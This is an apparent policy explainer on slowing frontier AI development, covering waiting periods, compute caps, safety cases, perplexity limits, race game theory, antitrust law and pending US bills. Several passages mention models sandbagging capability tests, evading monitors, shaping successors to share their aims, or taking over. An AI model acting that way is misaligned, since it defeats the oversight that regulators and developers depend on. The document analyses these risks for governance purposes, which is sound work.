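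The model's recent record is another reason for caution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in November that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast. They looked for the source of the error but could not reach strong conclusions.

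ronbodkin's forecast shows how much can depend on a single assumption. It is a variant of the same model in which AI improves only slowly at judging whether a promising experimental result has real value, and it puts TED-AI in February 2029. If AI improves at that skill as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves to June 2027. Estimates of a delay may be sturdier than estimates of a date, because some errors affect the forecasts with and without the wait equally. But the length of the delay still depends on how much each new model helps researchers.

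### Why Häggström's sum comes out higher

Häggström adds up six of Anthropic's 14-day waits to get a total delay of 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate a 37-day delay from the same wait, and Lifland estimates that it would delay TED-AI by about 28 days. Häggström's estimate is the longest, although he is far more pessimistic about the wait than Lifland. The three estimates use somewhat different end points, but they differ mainly because Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In the AI Futures Project's model, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

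Suppose each generation of Claude makes research twice as fast as the one before. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the older model would get through as much work as they could in 7 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back 7 days. Six such waits would delay them by 42 days, half of Häggström's total. If each generation made research only 25% faster, each wait would set them back 2.8 days, and six would delay them by about 17.

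The example also suggests why waiting delays TED-AI more than it delays the Superhuman AI Researcher. The company goes through more waits before it reaches TED-AI, and if progress is accelerating, the gap between the new model and the old one is larger at each wait.

All of these figures fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide that much time, and their figure of 126 days is about a third of a year. An agency could lengthen the wait, and the AI Futures Project has suggested periods of six and nine months.

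A waiting period does have an advantage over fixed limits on computing power. The AI Futures Project expects it to allow faster progress while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong, when researchers have most use for the time. It would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its aims. Lifland considers even the 14-day version worthwhile, partly because the company would gain practice.

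### Capping the computing power for AI research

A compute cap on AI research limits how many experiments and training runs a company can do, whether people or AI models design them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid self-improvement, by a year. That is at least twice the delay Lifland expects from a wait of 60 to 90 days. Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as Plan A or Plan S.

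In one example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. To show outsiders that it was keeping to a cap, the company would first log every job on its chips, including the user, chip type and hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Anything that helped make models more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also helped safety research. Finally, the company would publish the totals for an independent auditor to check.

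The most direct way to cheat would be to hide chips or mislabel jobs. A company could also pay another firm to generate training data on that firm's chips, or train on its own customers' conversations, which it had produced with computing power that counted as customer service. The AI Futures Project's August proposals would ban companies under such limits from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the limits if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with extensive access.

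Even a perfectly audited cap would let the company do more within its 15% as it learned to use computing power more efficiently. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz said that a very large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains. The cap would slow the experiments that lead to these gains, but regulators might still have to keep lowering it to hold the pace steady.

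Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any given detail, and concede that "capabilities research" is hard to define precisely. They still argue that almost every other kind of pacing would benefit from the same disclosures, because without them a company could ignore a rule on some of its chips and hide or misreport what those chips were doing.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases

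Amodei has more confidence in capability thresholds than the AI Futures Project does. In a passage quoted by Lifland, he favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". To go past a threshold, a company would usually have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to stop until it had answered their objections.

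A threshold is attractive because it slows a company only when it has failed to make its models safe enough, whereas a cap applies equally to careful and careless companies. Under a threshold, a company could earn permission to continue by using a safer but less efficient design, or by monitoring its models more closely. If it caught a model trying to pass its aims on to its successor, it would have a strong incentive to stop using that model, while a cap would only slow the work. In August, the AI Futures Project conceded that a good threshold system would be better than holding research to a constant share of computing power.

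The group also tried to put a number on acceptable risk, and its example is far looser than the standards of other industries. If the United States manages a takeoff alone while staying ahead of China, the example allows each of three companies to run an average risk of about 1% a month that AI takes over irreversibly. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours.

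Westover (2026) explains in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* why the group still prefers other methods for now. His main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis while companies pressed them for approval, and he expects that dangerous work would often continue with official approval. Auditors who instead counted the hours that chips spend on research would also face disputes, but they would not have to predict how an unfamiliar model will behave.

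He also thinks thresholds would act too late. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms long before any model reached a threshold, and rival governments might doubt a promise to stop later. For now, Westover wants the law to bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, to cap computing power for that research at 10% of its end-of-2026 level or even at zero, or to combine such rules. So although he objects to thresholds, he supports waiting periods, as Amodei does.

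A company could try to stay below a threshold by training its models to do badly on the relevant tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared. Westover worries that companies might avoid running the tests most likely to reveal dangerous behaviour, which would be harder to detect.

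METR has already disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's own thresholds. With extensive access to private data, METR reviewed the discussion in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report of the danger that AI would automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a law had required training to stop at that threshold, a well-informed outside evaluator could not have said with confidence whether the company was breaking it.

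### How much AI is speeding up AI research

A waiting period can slow progress only if new models are helping researchers substantially. The most detailed evidence that they are comes from Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and they guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

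The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at 80%. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

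The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation in which AI contributed much less to the acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody attributed that jump to help from AI, because coding agents were still too weak. Anthropic's models show a similar jump in late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same one-time gain later. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the present speed-up to AI.

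A similar dispute began after OpenAI published perplexity figures in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

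The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary human research could explain this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described the model it produced in about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all that work and its accumulated computing power together. gw is not certain this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one appears. If it is right, part of the recent rate comes from a backlog that will run out, and projecting that rate far into the future would be a mistake.

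Broader measures of ability have not shown the same sudden change. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that had received less review than METR's usual reports.

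There has probably been a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, but the evidence doesn't show how much of it comes from AI or whether it will last. If AI is contributing little, a waiting period would buy little time but also require little sacrifice, so the AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept one. A compute cap would buy time even then, because it would also slow human researchers, but it would require much more sacrifice from the companies and their customers.

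## Whether rival companies can agree on a shared limit

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days, but through a law that also binds his competitors. Most of the longer delays depend on rivals waiting too, because a company that waits alone falls behind. Competitors could in principle agree on a limit without Congress. OpenAI has proposed one, and Anthropic has raised objections and offered an alternative. A group of chatbot subscribers has sued, alleging that the companies are already colluding.

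### Why each company is tempted to race

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, must each choose between holding back and racing. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for A, then for B, in two versions of the game.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) | Assurance game (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Hold back | Race | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
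| Race | Hold back | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Race | Race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, company A scores higher by racing, whether company B holds back (5 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B. Both therefore race and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

The assurance game changes only the payoff for racing alone, which falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because the racer sees a real chance of losing control of what it builds. A now prefers to hold back if B does (3 against 2), but it still prefers to race if B races. Its choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half.

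In the assurance game, two companies can keep to a shared limit if an inspector reliably tells each what the other is doing. Once company A knows that company B is holding back, A wants to hold back too, so no punishment is needed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same news doesn't change A's choice by itself, because A still gains 2 points by racing against a restrained rival. To deter A from racing, the inspector's report has to trigger a penalty worth more than 2 points. If the inspector catches only half of all cheats, the penalty has to be worth more than 4 points.

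If the companies face the same choice every month, B can impose the penalty itself. It can hold back as long as A does, then race permanently once it learns that A is racing. A then gains 2 points for each month of undetected cheating and loses 2 for each month afterwards. If B finds out after one month, A is worse off from the third month on. If B takes six months, A comes out ahead in any contest shorter than a year. So a company that expects someone to build decisive AI within a year may cheat even if it is sure to be caught eventually.

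The frontier also has more than two companies, which makes trust harder. Suppose A has five rivals and the agreement fails if any one of them races. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is about 59%, and A should hold back in the assurance game. At 85% each, the chance falls to about 44%, and A should race.

Company leaders describe something like the assurance game. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, Pachocki believes that the labs genuinely want to slow down, but that any company that does so alone risks handing control of the technology to one that does not. Anthropic similarly said in June that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did.

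Such statements prove little, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains most when its rivals hold back and so would make them too. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. Altman and Brockman wrote on November 30 that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic has since given up six weeks. Neither company had a promise from the other, which suggests that a few weeks' lead is worth less to them than the prisoner's dilemma assumes, though a year's lead might still tempt them.

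Stanciuc noted that Altman has also said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That is a good rule for a company deciding whether to repair a fault, but it is harder to follow when being careful means falling permanently behind.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Companies cannot keep to a common limit without a common measure, and Pachocki proposed perplexity in his November essay. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. A token the model considered certain adds nothing to the loss. One to which it gave a 37% chance adds about 1 nat, the unit of loss, and one to which it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

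perplexity = exp(total loss in nats ÷ number of tokens)

A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

A good predictor of text can also compress it. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. He thinks surprising new abilities mainly come from progress on compression, so perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would remain useful even if AI systems did most of the development. He also thinks ordinary benchmarks are easier to game and more open to interpretation.

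The figures OpenAI published are average losses, which are the logarithms of perplexities. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief. Some news reports wrongly call these numbers perplexities, which cannot be less than 1. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which abilities. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. A limit in that range would therefore soon affect what the company could train.

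Developers would stay above the agreed loss until they reached a milestone in monitoring their models, and then set the next limit. Pachocki wants shared ways of evaluating models in this range to be ready by the time anyone uses such a model.

Loss has a practical advantage as the basis for a shared limit. A company can measure it throughout pretraining and forecast where a run will end, so it could stop before crossing the limit. By contrast, a company learns much of what it needs to know about a model's hacking ability only after later training, when the model already exists.

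### Why the text and the unit matter

Two companies can get different perplexities from models that predict text equally well. Suppose each model has a total loss of 300 nats on the same passage. One company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, so the average loss is 1.2 nats per token and the perplexity is 3.3. The other's splits it into 200 tokens, so the average is 1.5 nats and the perplexity is 4.5. A rule against perplexities below 4 would forbid the first model and allow the second.

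Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference. If the passage has 1,000 characters, both models lose 0.3 nats per character.

In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokens was not hard.

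The proposed unit is right, but the companies would also need to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, and some code is easier to predict than other code. An outside body would have to assemble a text that no company had trained on. It would then have to watch each company run its model on that text, or run the models itself.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect that a reasonable third party could make such a dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). A leak would do less harm than it does with most tests, because a company that trained on the leaked text would get a lower loss and so move closer to the limit.

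### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the effort to find shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is its weak link to what a finished model can do. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

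| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

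OpenAI is an even stronger example. Mowshowitz observed that its pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's loss, they could still have built nearly everything OpenAI released in that period, including its reasoning models. A ceiling would slow OpenAI more today, because its pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

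Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure. A company close to the ceiling would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model built never to produce the letter Z. The model gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its loss and perplexity are infinite, yet it may be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice that trick, but other changes are harder to judge because a company could have honest reasons for making them. It might train a model to predict several tokens at once, change how it splits text into tokens, or add training data that spoils the model's predictions in ways that are hard to undo.

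Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data and use extra training to look for hidden ability, as auditors might under a capability threshold. The auditors would need much more access for this than for collecting a number from each company. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

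Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, perhaps applied to smaller pretrained models. "That may be a more dangerous path," he warns. Pachocki's own September warning about training on very hard objectives supports him, since a limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards more of that training.

Larsen and colleagues think companies could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently through later training alone. That system could then most likely build even smarter ones despite the ceiling. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods they were not allowed to use. If someone stole these methods, or one company broke the agreement, progress could jump close to where it would have been without the agreement. Waiting periods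 create a similar backlog of unused models, and compute caps create one of unused chips.

### How strong the objections are

Pachocki anticipated much of Kaplan's criticism. According to Larsen and colleagues, his essay lists four weaknesses of perplexity: companies' figures are hard to compare, the measure is far removed from tests of specific dangers, it misses advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

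Larsen and colleagues think even the simple version is worthwhile if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that a perplexity limit is incomplete because it doesn't cover later training, but that it would do harm only if companies adopted it instead of something better. Once a standard exists, its members could amend it as they learned how companies evaded it. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, called perplexity "a natural metric" for many kinds of pacing and hoped other companies would publish their figures.

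A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it would count improvements from better algorithms as well as from more chips. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed the number was higher. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed those models, and as algorithms improve, the same limit would allow more capable models every year.

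Kaplan would track three things together:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Evaluators embedded in each company would verify the results on models that outsiders cannot use. This combination would cover reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not capture, and would test directly for two of the dangers that prompted the calls for a slowdown.

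It would also be harder to turn into a rule. A company can make a model do badly on capability tests, as it can on perplexity. Automated research is hard to measure too, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its warning threshold showed. Using three measures also gives companies more to argue about before anyone stops. A perplexity limit combined with Kaplan's measures would be harder to evade than either alone, and neither scientist has ruled out combining them.

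### What the companies have published

On November 22 OpenAI published losses for its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased internal model. The company acknowledges that the test text is a small sample. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may have produced the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures and complained that it had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan published figures and named an alternative on December 4. Anthropic's curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best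 released model. Because Anthropic used its own text and units, readers can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height.

Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind", and the exchange took only twelve days. It shows that one leading company will reveal a closely held secret after another has done so. Trust might begin this way in the assurance game. But publishing a curve does not delay a model, and the new data show that both companies have unreleased models stronger than those they sell. This gives each a reason to worry about what the other will do next.

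Neither company has proposed a number for the first limit or a date for adopting it. Pachocki's milestone is also vague. He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring only as an example, and did not explain how anyone would recognise an adequate one or who would judge it. The Rupture Brief pointed out that OpenAI's two November essays mention no outside verifier or government overseer, so each lab would score itself on its own code. Such an agreement would lack the reliable check that restraint depends on in both versions of the game.

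The lack of a number is partly a scientific problem. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Negotiators could choose a loss of 0.70 because Pachocki expects important changes there, but they could not show that 0.71 was safe. They might still agree on a number just to have a stopping point, as drivers accept a speed limit without proof that it is exactly right.

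The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has taken OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how.

In November Altman suggested the White House Accord as a setting for such discussions. The companies had agreed under the Accord to establish standards and best practices, and he thought a discussion of perplexity could serve that goal. The Accord gives its signers a reason to meet but does not require them to agree on a limit.

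### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other large developers appear to have taken no clear public position on Pachocki's ceiling or Kaplan's alternative, but their earlier statements and commitments give some idea of their views.

Google has gone furthest toward accepting a shared limit. The head of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay, which called for agreed limits, and Pichai signed the Accord. Newsroom America also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their research on AI-powered cryptography, which the US National Security Agency is considering restricting. The three rivals stopped at about the same time, but this was an easier case than a general limit because the danger was specific, a government agency was paying attention, and the companies could continue all their other work.

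Musk has also endorsed Amodei's essay and signed the Accord for xAI. Zuckerberg signed for Meta, and the chief scientist of Meta AI signed the employees' statement in July. Microsoft was not among the Accord's six signers. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape human control, but this promise covers only Microsoft's own work.

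All four companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so they have accepted in principle that a developer should stop at some threshold. But a shared limit would take away each company's right to set its own threshold.

A company some way behind the leaders has little to lose by signing, because it could keep improving its models up to the limit while the leaders could not advance. This might make agreement easier than it looks, but such a company's signature would be little evidence that it would stop at the limit. The agreement would also become harder to keep as more companies gathered just below the limit, because any of them could take the lead by exceeding it.

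### Why an agreement might be illegal

An agreement between rival companies to limit their models' capabilities could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements between competitors to restrict output as one of the clearest examples. Such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices or worse products. A shared limit would deliberately give customers less capable models than competition would have produced. A court might consider the limit's benefits before condemning it, since a limit on capability is not an ordinary limit on output, but the companies could not count on that.

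Safety concerns might not protect companies that agree on a shared AI limit from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. Companies that defended a shared AI limit by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

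Regulators have also acted against agreements on the pace of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An AI limit would also involve competitors deciding together how fast a technology may improve, although it would hold back a dangerous product rather than a cleaner one.

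Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. A company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. Publishing loss figures is safer than exchanging them privately, and courts are generally more lenient toward technical standards that leave each company free to decide what to sell. Competitors may also lobby jointly for a law, even one that would restrict them all. A mutual promise not to train beyond a certain point would make Pachocki's plan effective, but it carries the greatest risk.

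### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On September 18, six days after Amodei published his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for slowing AI by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

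The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed. Companies do not break the law merely by behaving alike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need facts that point to an actual agreement. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one, particularly as their companies went on releasing models. A signed limit would prove there was one. Successful plaintiffs in such cases can recover three times their losses, so lawyers at any large AI company would hesitate to let it sign.

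Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Both may be right, because they could be referring to different kinds of work. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves and delayed training without a waiver, and could probably develop a common test without one. A binding limit is more likely to need one, and a waiver for talks might not protect any resulting agreement unless the government wrote it to do so.

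David Sacks suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI agree not to build superintelligence. Antitrust law might forbid such an agreement, but Sacks opposed relief from that law.

In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than a new statute, and the government could withdraw it if companies used safety talks to fix prices or keep out competitors.

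The experts' answer suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust enforcement, had not settled the matter by then. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, leaving companies with less guidance. In cybersecurity, the agencies jointly stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement for AI could cover reports of dangerous model behaviour and common tests, though probably not a limit on development.

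A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a proposed plan, a procedure known as a business review. Subscribers could still sue after a favourable answer. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it for a shared AI limit would require the administration's support, and the president has ruled out a slowdown.

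Congress could remove the legal risk by imposing the limit itself, because companies would then not need to agree with one another. A statute could also penalize companies that exceed the limit, which would counter the incentive to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

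## Whether legislatures will make limits binding

A law could impose limits that rival companies cannot safely agree on among themselves. As of early December 2026, members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals. Representative Lori Trahan has revised a bill called the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and only the SAFE AI Act would directly let the government limit how fast companies improve their models.

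### How the three proposals compare

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ over who does the testing and how much the government may demand.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
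|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft, December 2 |
| Developers covered | Those building frontier models | Those building advanced models | Those building frontier models |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
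| Power over release | Government may block dangerous models | Developer needs approval first | Commerce Secretary may block dangerous models |
| Power over pace | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator may limit growth in capabilities or in what goes into development |

The FRONTIER Act began with support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version required model cards (summaries of what a model can do and how its developer tested it), risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, and the duties varied by developer size. Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under it, outside verifiers would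 probably have to judge a company largely by its own plans. The audits under the White House Accord have the same weakness.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system under which companies could not release an advanced model without approval. In September, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and wanted a law requiring every company to have them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

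The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's five principles. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before staff or customers used it. Models would have to meet government standards, and companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. The sponsors published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on December 2. When the outline came out, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments from experts, so the details may change before anyone introduces the bill.

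Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a much stricter bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). This goes further than even MIRI's proposed halt, which governments could lift once researchers had solved alignment.

### Which provisions would slow development

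Audits, model cards and incident reports make AI development more visible but barely slow it. A company can train its next model while an auditor reads documents about the last one. The FRONTIER Act consists mostly of such measures. Its power to block a dangerous model could delay a particular product, but a company that expected no objection would have little reason to slow down.

Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release any model until it had a licence. This would delay revenue and give customers some protection. But, as with the White House's plans for vetting models, the company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

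The SAFE AI Act would close that gap by requiring tests before internal use. If evaluators took 30 days to test a new model, the company's researchers would have to wait 30 days to use it. This would resemble Amodei's proposed waiting period, except that its length would depend on the tests. Companies would press the evaluators to finish quickly, and an understaffed agency might unintentionally delay research for months.

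The draft would also give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. CAISI could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or restrict the inputs they use to build frontier models. Computing power is the obvious input to restrict, so this could be a legal basis for a compute cap on AI research. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

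A limit on inputs such as chips would be easier to apply than a limit on capability growth. To limit growth, CAISI would need an accepted measure of capability, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which to use. Chips are easier to count, but a limit on them would need regular tightening, like any compute cap.

However, the draft permits CAISI to set these limits but doesn't require it to. The agency belongs to a department whose head the president can fire at will, and Trump has ruled out a slowdown. So even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in 2027, the law might not slow AI development before the next president takes office in January 2029. Companies could also challenge the limits in court. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and a phrase like "meaningful human oversight"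 can be read in many ways.

### The eighteen-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Evaluators would start work in about July 2028 if the president signed it in January 2027, or in mid-2029 if he signed it at the end of 2027. In the faster version of ronbodkin's forecast, AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks arrives in June 2027, before either date.

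There are ordinary reasons for such a delay, since an agency has to hire people who understand frontier models, write standards and give companies time to comply. Still, Congress could make some measures take effect sooner, such as a fixed waiting period before internal use, which would need less preparation than a full set of safety tests.

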